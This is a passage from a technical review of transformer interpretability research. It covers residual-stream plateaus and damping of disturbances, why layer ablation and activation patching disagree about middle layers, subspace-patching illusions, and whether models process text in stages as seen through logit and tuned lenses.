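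which is 1.05 for $p = 2.3$, 1.12 for $p = 3$, and 1.41 when $p$ is so large that only the bigger component counts. If one direction is more sensitive than the other, the method first rescales each by its own breaking point.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B. The researchers rotated the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of each of 30 five-token texts, and measured how far the stream at the second-to-last layer moved from its normal value. They counted a plateau as broken when the median response exceeded half the maximum response to the less responsive of the two directions.

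The main candidates for features were 33 contrastive directions, each the average difference in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered concepts like gender and wealth, natural languages, and programming languages. Two other kinds came from automatic searches. Sparse autoencoders learn to break each activation into a few components, and MELBO searches for directions with the largest effect on later layers. The other three kinds in the table are controls.

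| Kind of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The strictest control is the difference between random prompts, which is built like a contrastive direction except that the paired prompts share no concept. Its exponent is about 2, so being a difference between real activations is unlikely to explain by itself why $p$ is above 2 for contrastive directions.

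The result for contrastive directions held in five more models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. It also held with other kinds of text, other ways of measuring the response, and disturbances at layers 5, 10 and 20. In all these settings, the median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

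An exponent of 2 would be hard to reconcile with error correction in superposition. The response would then depend on a sum of squares, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and there are more features than dimensions. A sum of squares also cannot make two perpendicular directions both more sensitive than all their mixtures.

But the measured effect is small, since at $p = 2.3$ an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure disturbance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. They measured exponents of 3 to 3.4 in a toy network with known features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so these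 numbers may not carry over to language models.

A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with high $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider whether later layers move any unusual activation back towards the set of normal ones, without treating features as fixed directions.

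A layer's update presumably consists largely of features, the directions in which the models in the study were least robust. A model may therefore tolerate the deletion of a layer less well than it tolerates random noise of the same size as that layer's update.

### Injected vectors fade, but their effects can remain

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, at the tokens of one sentence, and compared the result with a normal run. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and their difference along the injected direction shrank roughly exponentially. Dilution cannot explain the shrinking difference, because that measure isn't divided by the length of the stream.

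However, the measure covers only the injected direction, and a disturbance can rotate into other directions without shrinking. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. When a disturbance applied at layer 0 reached layer 1, it was about 2.8% as long as the stream, slightly larger than one applied directly at layer 1, but its component along the original direction was only 24% of the expected size.

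Hahami and colleagues also found that the injected vector still affected later computation. When they injected it at layer 2 and asked the model which of ten sentences contained it, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens showed the right answer emerging gradually between layers 4 and 20. The vector was fading at its original position while the model used information about it elsewhere.

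### Noise at different depths

A closer parallel to layer deletion comes from Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*. They added random noise to the output of one layer of Llama 2 7B at a time. The noise was 1% as long as the stream, about the size of the error from pruning that sets individual weights to zero. They then measured the relative size of the disturbance at every later layer $k$:

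$$R_k = \frac{\|\tilde h_k - h_k\|}{\|h_k\|}$$

where $\tilde h_k$ is the disturbed stream. Noise added in early layers usually grew, while noise added in middle and late layers shrank steadily. This resembles the pattern for deleted layers, with a fragile start and a robust middle. The amount of absorption varied considerably even between layers a few positions apart, and other models had the same overall pattern.

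Part of the shrinkage could be dilution, because $R_k$ falls whenever the stream grows and the disturbance doesn't. Jing and colleagues also found that the stream's direction moved back towards normal, but dilution would do that too. A second test is better evidence that later layers respond to the disturbance, because noise of only 0.01% grew with depth wherever they injected it, although dilution should have been the same. They attribute the difference to nonlinear parts of the network that respond only to larger disturbances. They rule out rounding errors because the change from growth to absorption is gradual, but rounding errors would also become dominant gradually as the noise gets smaller.

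Growth after an early disturbance is compatible with the plateaus found at early layers, because a plateau shows only that the model responds much less to small changes than to large ones. Growth from 1% to 3% of the stream still looks flat on a graph where the response beyond the plateau's edge is many times larger.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested much larger disturbances in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the residual stream with points on a two-dimensional plane fitted to normal activations. The stream recovered best after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, and poorly after those at layers 0 and 31. But they used only one sentence. They also measured recovery only within the plane, so most of the disturbance could have persisted outside it.

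Other evidence gives less support to damping. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, found that small changes to a prompt's embeddings can make the stream diverge from its normal course in sudden jumps as the model writes its answer. They also found that attention and MLPs amplify disturbances while normalisation and residual connections counteract this, whereas Shinkle and Heimersheim attribute plateaus to the MLPs. The two analyses concern disturbances of different sizes, so both could be right. Results also vary between models. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) finds that disturbances from input errors partly fade in Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B but mostly build up in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5.

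### Does a missing layer fit inside a plateau?

Most of these experiments disturb an early layer and measure how the middle layers change the disturbance, so they don't show what happens when a middle layer is missing. Jing's study does add noise at middle layers, but the noise is only 1% as long as the stream. A middle layer's update can be much larger, up to almost half the stream's length in the small Pythia model that Liu's group measured.

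Plateau experiments also usually change a single token position, while deleting a layer changes every position. After a deletion, attention in later layers can bring disturbances from earlier positions into the last position.

To connect the two, researchers could remove a layer's update gradually:

$$h_{s+1} = h_s + (1-\lambda)\,F_s(h_s)$$

The layer works normally at $\lambda = 0$ and is fully removed at $\lambda = 1$. If the output stays nearly unchanged up to $\lambda = 1$ and changes sharply only beyond it, the deletion lies within a plateau. Adding random vectors of the same length as the missing update would provide a control. If these changed the output as little as the deletion does, general damping would be a sufficient explanation. If only the deletion left the output nearly unchanged, the explanation would have to be specific to that update, such as self-repair.

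No published study appears to have compared the size of a deleted layer's update with the width of a plateau in this way. Patrawala and colleagues came closest by varying the strength of a layer's update in the next layer's input, but they did not follow the disturbance to the output.

The numbers can be compared only roughly. Liu's group use 26 degrees as the typical angle by which a middle layer turns the activations in Pythia 410M, and the plateau in GPT-2 Small extends to about 40 degrees. The change caused by removing a layer could therefore fall within the plateau. But the 40-degree figure applies to one token position just after the first layer, where nearly the whole network remains to damp the change. The plateau is probably narrower in the middle layers.

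## Why do ablation and activation patching disagree about middle layers?

Deleting one middle layer often has little effect on a model's predictions, yet patching experiments have identified middle layers as where a model retrieves a fact or determines its answer. Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different properties of a layer. In the best-known case, they also altered very different amounts of the network.

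### How causal tracing singled out the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they call causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored chosen activations from the normal run to measure how much of the lost probability this recovered.

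Restoring the residual stream just before the prediction helped a great deal, as expected. More surprisingly, restoring it in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped, recovering 8.7 of the 18.6 lost percentage points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token around the same depth recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng's group also restored the stream while holding the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped, while restoring a later one still did. Holding the attention sublayers in the same way did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the last token.

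Neither headline number measures a single layer's contribution. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have written at that position. For the MLP figure, the researchers restored ten consecutive MLP outputs at once, about a fifth of all the MLPs in the model. When they restored one MLP at a time, the effects were generally negligible, and they inferred that the decisive information builds up over several layers.

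Middle layers look decisive when ten are patched together and dispensable when one is deleted, so the disagreement is partly due to the number of layers changed. When Zhang and Nanda patched single MLPs in the same model, they found only a weak peak at layer 15. They also found that jointly patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. One possible reason is that patching a window keeps noisy information from re-entering through the layers in between. Another is that several layers together do something that none of them does alone.

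Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, citing an earlier finding that layers can swap places with little effect. If so, deleting any one of them should do little harm to factual recall. This roughly fits the results of Nepal and colleagues on trivia questions, where no single layer stood out.

### Enough to carry the answer, or needed for it?

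The two methods can still disagree when researchers apply them to exactly the same component. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back. Ablating it in a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

| How the model uses A and B | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
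|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Answer returns | Answer stays |
| It needs both | Answer does not return | Answer is lost |

If middle layers duplicate one another's work, each looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. Self-repair also makes a layer look dispensable under ablation, because a backup component takes over.

Patching can also make a component seem responsible for work that earlier components did. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the neuron's clean value brings "Prize" back, because that value was computed from a clean "Nobel" and a clean "Peace". Restoring only the head has no effect. Patching from the corrupted run into the clean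 one shows that the model needs the head as well. A component in the middle of a network can carry the results of many earlier components in this way.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, requires several kinds of evidence before accepting that a circuit produces a behaviour. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples. This is a sensible standard for a whole circuit, but applied to one layer at a time, it would reject every layer in a redundant group, because the remaining layers can still produce the behaviour when one is ablated.

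### A disagreement that needs no backup

The disagreement may also have causes other than redundancy and self-repair. Suppose a model outputs "Rome" when an internal score is negative and "Paris" when it is positive, and the score is the sum of two components' contributions. On the Colosseum prompt each contributes −0.5, and on the Eiffel Tower prompt each contributes +1.

| Change to the Colosseum run | Score | Answer |
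|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Rome |
| Remove one component | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Rome |
| Give one component its Eiffel Tower value | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | Paris |

Neither component's output changes when the other is removed or patched. The results differ because removal only takes away support for "Rome", whereas the patch also adds support for "Paris". The patch changes the score by 1.5 and the removal by 0.5.

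*A Theory of Conditional Collapse* contains this example as part of a general theorem. The theorem concerns a model whose internal state and score on input $x$ have the form

$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad s(x) = \psi(F(x)) + b$$

Each component $i$ writes an amount $\alpha_i(x)$ of a fixed direction $v_i$. The linear function $\psi$ reads the score from the state, $b$ is a constant, and the sign of $s(x)$ decides the answer. With $\beta_i = \psi(v_i)$, patching component $i$ from input $A$ into a run on input $B$ changes the score by

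$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big)$$

while ablating it in the run on $B$ changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

The patch therefore measures how much the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the ablation measures how large the contribution is on one of them. Either can be large when the other is small. For any number of components above one, there are cases where patching any one component flips the answer but ablating any one leaves it unchanged.

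Ablation can also reveal an effect that patching misses. If a component contributes −0.9 on both prompts and the rest of the model contributes +0.4 on the Colosseum prompt, removing the component flips the answer, but patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give a realistic example with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that respond differently to the two politicians, but misses any component that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

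The theorem makes strong assumptions: the components combine additively, the score is linear, and the intervention leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The paper also assumes that the directions span few dimensions, but the proof does not use this. Given the other assumptions, the proof takes two lines of algebra. The result is useful because it shows that a layer can be decisive under patching and dispensable under ablation even without self-repair.

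The last assumption is the least realistic for a middle layer, because many later layers respond to its output. The paper gives some idea of how much this matters in small transformers trained to look up a value from a key, which the prompt shows either directly or in disguise. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, the theory's predictions of the ablated network's answers were less accurate when the components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83).

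In another network of this kind, patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, while ablating the weights that feed the same site left 57% of answers correct. The gap is real but not extreme, because the ablation also did considerable damage. A search had also chosen this site because patching it worked.

### Layer 12 in a small Qwen model

A clearer example comes from Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a 24-layer model. In 2026, a data scientist doing a first serious interpretability project gave it a list of four fruits (Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango), repeated three of them, and had it name the missing one. The answer was "Mango" after "Peach, Orange, Grape" and "Orange" after "Peach, Mango, Grape". The score was the logit for "Mango" minus the logit for "Orange", which was +9.35 on the first prompt and −10.72 on the second.

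Copying layer 12's attention output from the first run into the second restored 79.9% of the difference between these scores, but removing the same attention sublayer from the first run left 92.6% of the score. These results would usually be taken to mean that layer 12 attention is nearly sufficient for the answer but hardly necessary.

Removing it from the second run, by contrast, moved the score from −10.72 to +0.08, so the model lost its preference for "Orange". The second prompt is an undamaged version of the same puzzle with a different answer, but the investigator treated it as corrupted and concluded that the computation is redundant under normal conditions and becomes necessary when the input is corrupted.

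The order of the fruits may explain the asymmetry better. In the first prompt, the count follows the order of the original list, so the model could find "Mango" by repeating the list. In the second prompt, repeating what came after "Grape and" would give the wrong fruit. Layer 12 may be needed only when copying fails, and prompts with other orders could test this.

The model also departs from the additive theorem. Judging by the two removals, the sublayer contributes about +0.69 to the score on the first prompt and −10.80 on the second. If these contributions added up, the patch would have moved the score by 11.49, or 57% of the gap, but it moved the score by 79.9% of the gap. Assuming that the patch and the removals covered the same token positions, the extra movement must come from later layers responding differently to the two interventions.

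Patching the sublayer's 16 attention heads one at a time would have missed most of the effect. Two of the heads each restored 17.2% when patched alone, but together they restored 74.8%.

These results come from a single pair of prompts, so they illustrate how the two methods can disagree but not how often they do. At least one result also still needs an explanation. Patching the first layer's MLP restored about 99.5% of the score. The investigator attributes this to noise, arguing that the patch barely changed anything, but a patch that changed nothing would restore 0%.

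### Noise or a different landmark?

Patching results depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five MLPs at a time. When they added noise to the subject, they saw a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

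They suspect that noise gives the model an input unlike anything in its training and disrupts more than the relevant fact. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and sentences such as the one in which John gives Mary a drink. On normal prompts, the name mover heads give 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping a name preserves this pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. After noise is added, the heads split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers then repairs the answer much less than it does after a swap.

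Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. Still, the prominence of the middle MLPs in factual recall depends partly on the choice of corruption and metric. The table shows the total effect of patching MLPs at the subject's last token, divided by the effect at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
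|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the subject clearly dominates when the effect is measured by probability, but when it is measured by logit difference, that token is only slightly ahead after swapping tokens and falls behind after adding noise. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, patching in such a component can lower it by at most three percentage points, however strong the component's effect is. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and measuring the logit difference.

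They also found that which heads seem to matter can depend on which word they change in the prompt. Patching missed most of the three name movers when they altered the second mention of the subject's name, but nearly every variant of patching found all three when they altered the first mention of each name.

### Can a patch wake a dormant pathway?

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to isolate a single piece of information. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two inputs and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching along $v$ from $A$ into $B$ gives

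$$h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace of activations can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. For example, a network that should copy its input $x$ could have three neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The output comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no influence on it and the second is always zero.

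Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third neuron, adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to $(1, 0, 1)$. The result is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for $x = 5$. The patch works by using variation in the first neuron, which can't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally silent.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0). An optimisation procedure found a direction there that, when patched, seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching the MLP's whole activation had no such effect, and earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in nearly every MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. If they are right, a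 middle layer can look decisive under patching simply because of where it is.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". To detect an illusion, Makelov's group removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. Wu's group applied this test to the third neuron in the toy network, which carries the signal. Patching the remaining part of its direction changed the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The test would therefore classify the correct direction as an illusion. Wu's group regards the unexpected directions as facts about how the network represents information.

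They also question the experimental evidence. Patching along the direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the average logit difference by 46.7%, but the model gave the intended answer only 4.2% of the time. A logit difference can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's group fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it might not work on others.

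The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't show that subspace patching can reliably find where a model does something. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found that patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP. Both groups therefore agree that the MLP carries hardly any of the position information, and the large change in logit difference from patching it was a poor guide to its role. Causal tracing is less prone to this problem because Meng's group copied whole outputs rather than selected directions.

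### What did the ablation actually remove?

Ablation results need as much care as patching results, because the damage depends on what replaces the missing output. Besides zero, mean and resample ablation, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. Since no other constant does less damage, this method comes closest to measuring only the effect of removing input-specific information.

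An ablation can also leave the information in place. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some variable from the stream, and then delete the direction the probe uses. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each deletion, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked (for example, 98.8% after deletion and 98.7% before). If the stream holds the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, deleting the first copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second copy.

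Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly until no linear probe could do better than chance. Deleting this information, which had looked irrelevant, removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy of two small pretrained models fine-tuned to track a running state. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%.

Deleting a layer removes even less, because everything that earlier layers wrote stays in the residual stream. If the deletion does little damage, the model can do without what that layer adds, but it may still need the information in the stream at that depth, which is what a stream patch tests. The stream at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL can therefore be decisive for recalling a fact even if the model barely needs layer 15 itself.

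Replacing a layer's output also shifts the residual stream, and some places in a network may tolerate any shift better than others. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, added a control for this. They replaced the output of each attention or Mamba sublayer in several image classifiers with its average. They then applied a shift of the same length at the same place, but with its components shuffled so that it no longer corresponded to what the sublayer had computed. If the two shifts do equal damage, we can infer little about the sublayer's content from that damage.

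In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines both kinds of sublayer, removing one sublayer lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled shifts had almost the same effect, within 0.05 points. The damage depended on location, with shifts of similar relative size lowering accuracy by 0.58 points at one sublayer and 0.08 at another. In DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version in some layers, but by much less than the shuffled version in the first layer. The difference between real and shuffled ablation therefore varies by network, and it still needs to be tested in language models.

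Removing sublayers together showed that the network needed the information they held, even where single ablations had revealed almost nothing about content. Removing all six attention sublayers of the small MambaVision model caused a loss of 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Shuffled shifts at the same six places, arranged to line up with one another as the real shifts do, caused a loss only about two and a half times the sum of their separate losses.

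## Does the pattern show that a model works in stages?

Lad and colleagues think models are fragile at the ends and robust in the middle because layers at different depths do different kinds of work. They propose four stages and look for signs of each in intact models.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence from intact models |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention favours nearby tokens |
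| Feature engineering | Works out what the words mean in context | Word-sense probes improve until about mid-depth |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | The logit lens approaches the final prediction, and "prediction neurons" become common |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and settles the probabilities | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons |

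Lad and colleagues call these stages "universal" in their preprint. In the abstract of the published version, they drop that word and rename the last stage "residual calibration". They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### Joining tokens and building features

Models often receive a word in pieces and have to join them before they can use its meaning. Lad's group found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens was highest in the early layers. This fits the first stage, but it doesn't show that those layers join the pieces.

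Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested that with activation patching. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. Near the end of the network, they compared the stream at the second piece with the stream for the whole word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

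They then copied the second layer's attention output from successful runs into failed ones. On average, this single patch moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. As a control, they tried ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no joining. On a measure that works for both cases, the patch closed 6% of the gap for these pairs and 51% for split words.

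Across twelve models, joining tokens into words took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative positions into attention, and five to ten layers in models that learn a vector for each position, such as GPT-2. The method only works for words that also exist as a single token, but the first stage seems real for those words.

But it matches the deletion results poorly. In Llama 2 7B, the second piece received nothing useful from the first piece until the second layer. In models like GPT-2, joining continues well past the layers where deletion is catastrophic. The first layer is therefore probably fragile for some other reason, such as because it acts as an extension of the embedding.

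For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar peak on 32 tasks such as clustering and retrieval. Vectors from 25–75% of the way through the network did 10–20% better than those nearer the ends.

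Over the same early layers, the logit lens predictions stayed high in entropy and far from the model's final predictions until about halfway through the model. Lad interprets this to mean that the first half builds features and the second half uses them to predict the next token.

### How to find a prediction neuron

Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w$ to the stream. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit:

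$$e = w\,W_{out}$$

For a typical neuron, these effects form roughly a bell curve. Lad's group looked for neurons that strongly affect a small set of tokens, using two statistics over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{e_t-\bar e}{s}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{e_t-\bar e}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $\bar e$ is the mean effect and $s$ is the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme, and the sign of the skew shows which side they are on. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

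Suppose a neuron raises the logits of 50 tokens ending in "-ing" by 1 and doesn't change the other 49,950. The distribution of its effects across all the tokens has a skew of about 32 and a kurtosis of about 1,000, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. If the neuron lowered the same 50 logits by 1 instead, the skew would be about −32 and the kurtosis would stay the same.

Prediction neurons became common around the middle of the network, peaked at about 85% of its depth and then declined. Suppression neurons increased sharply near the end and outnumbered prediction neurons in the last few layers. These counts come from the weights alone, so they are independent of the deletion experiments. But they only show what a neuron would do if it fired, not how often it fires. They also miss any early neuron that supports a prediction in a form that later layers have to translate first.

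### Do the last layers sharpen the prediction?

To test the fourth stage, Lad and colleagues repeated five layers at a time, running each layer twice in a row. Layers 5 to 9, for example, would run in the order 5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9. Repeating layers in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating layers in the first half.

Late layers therefore tend to make the model more confident, but the test can't show that they do it by suppressing leftovers. Suppose two tokens compete and the leader is ahead by 2 logits, which gives it a probability of 88%. If a layer that contributed 1 of those logits runs again and adds another, the leader's probability rises to 95%. The increase is the same whether the layer raises the leader's logit or lowers its rival's, so the result fits the third stage as well as the fourth.

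The very last layers may make predictions less certain rather than sharpening them. Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to their family-relations task, and in every model the lens gave family words a very high probability from about two thirds of the way up. Entropy fell over these layers but rose again in the final ones, and in almost all the models some probability moved away from family words. They suggest that the final layers may be adjusting how confident the model is, which fits "calibration" better than "sharpening". Suppression neurons could do either job, since they could make a prediction less certain by lowering the leading token or more certain by lowering its rivals.

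### Early guesses, later refinement

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a more gradual process, in which a model makes a crude guess at once and keeps revising it. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens that first passes the stream through a trained linear map:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_{out}$$

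Training fits the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ separately for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

On random Wikipedia extracts, the lens mostly showed very common tokens in the early layers. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the final layer. Early predictions of rare tokens almost always changed.

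How early the right token appeared depended on the type of word and its position in the answer. Words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. In Pythia, when the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model already has the earlier ones, as when "City" follows "New York".

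On multiple-choice questions, the two accounts largely agree. Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options, such as A to D, rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and that the model chose between them later. A patching experiment supports this without using a lens. The researchers copied the residual stream at the answer position from a question about sentiment into an exam question. After an early patch, the model still answered with a letter, but after a late one it answered "positive" or "negative". A late enough patch is bound to cause this switch because it carries the whole answer, but in three of the four models the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top.

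The accounts conflict over ordinary text. If a model's prediction of "the" is already fixed by layer 5 of 32, it was made well within what should be the feature-building stage. Lad's caveat that tokens may follow different paths allows for this, but it also means the four stages describe an average over tokens.

### Can the lens create a change at mid-depth?

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores predictions in the form the output matrix reads. If early layers use a different form, a prediction could be present many layers before the lens detects it.

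Suppose the stream holds the right answer at full strength from the start, but along a direction perpendicular to the one the output matrix reads. Each of 30 layers then turns it 3 degrees closer. If a perfect reading gives the answer a logit of 15 and 50,000 other tokens have logits of 0, the lens shows the following:

| Layer | Probability of the answer under the logit lens |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% |
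| 10 | 3% |
| 15 | 45% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 30 | 98% |

The answer seems to form around the middle, although the model knew it all along and every layer made the same small turn.

Real models show signs of this problem. Gupta's group found that in the early layers, the logit lens mostly produced tokens outside the thousand most common, almost the reverse of what the tuned lens produced. The two lenses' results became more similar with depth. Some of the mid-depth change in Lad's logit-lens curves could therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

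The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. If the early stream contains no usable information about the next token, a trained lens can do no better than predict common tokens, and the vector $b_l$ lets it do that whatever the stream contains. In that case, the early "guesses" may come from the lens. Gupta and colleagues checked that the lens gave common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that had only learned token frequencies would also pass that check. In a stronger test, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on training cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

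Some signs of a mid-depth change don't depend on a lens. The word-sense probes perform best at mid-depth, and Csordás and colleagues found that the layers' updates change direction relative to the residual stream at about the same depth. In Lad's swap experiments, the MLPs stop resembling their neighbours about halfway through the model. Something seems to change near the middle, but these measurements don't show that the model switches there from building features to making predictions.

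### Other ways to divide the network

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases instead of four, with borders at about 20% and 85% of the depth. The borders depend on one token, the marker at the start of the text. At some early layer, its stream vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than those of the other tokens, and the difference shrinks again near the end. In between, many attention heads direct most of their attention to this marker and so add almost nothing to the stream. Deleting those heads' output should therefore have little effect, which could be one more reason why middle layers are robust.

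An experiment on Llama 3 8B gives this account causal support. When the researchers removed the first layer's MLP output at the marker only, the marker's vector stayed close to the usual length, and no heads concentrated their attention on it at any depth. Deleting that model's whole first layer would remove the same output, which may add to the damage. This effect can't explain fragile first layers in general, however, because in Pythia 410M the marker's vector starts growing only at layer 5.

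The two groups also disagree about where attention is most local. Lad's group found it most local in the early layers, whereas Queipo-de-Llano's group found it broad there and sharply local near the end, at least in models with rotary position encoding. Part of the disagreement may come from the marker. Heads that put most of their attention on it have little left for the previous five tokens, so Lad's measure of local attention would drop in the middle layers whether or not the model had finished joining words.

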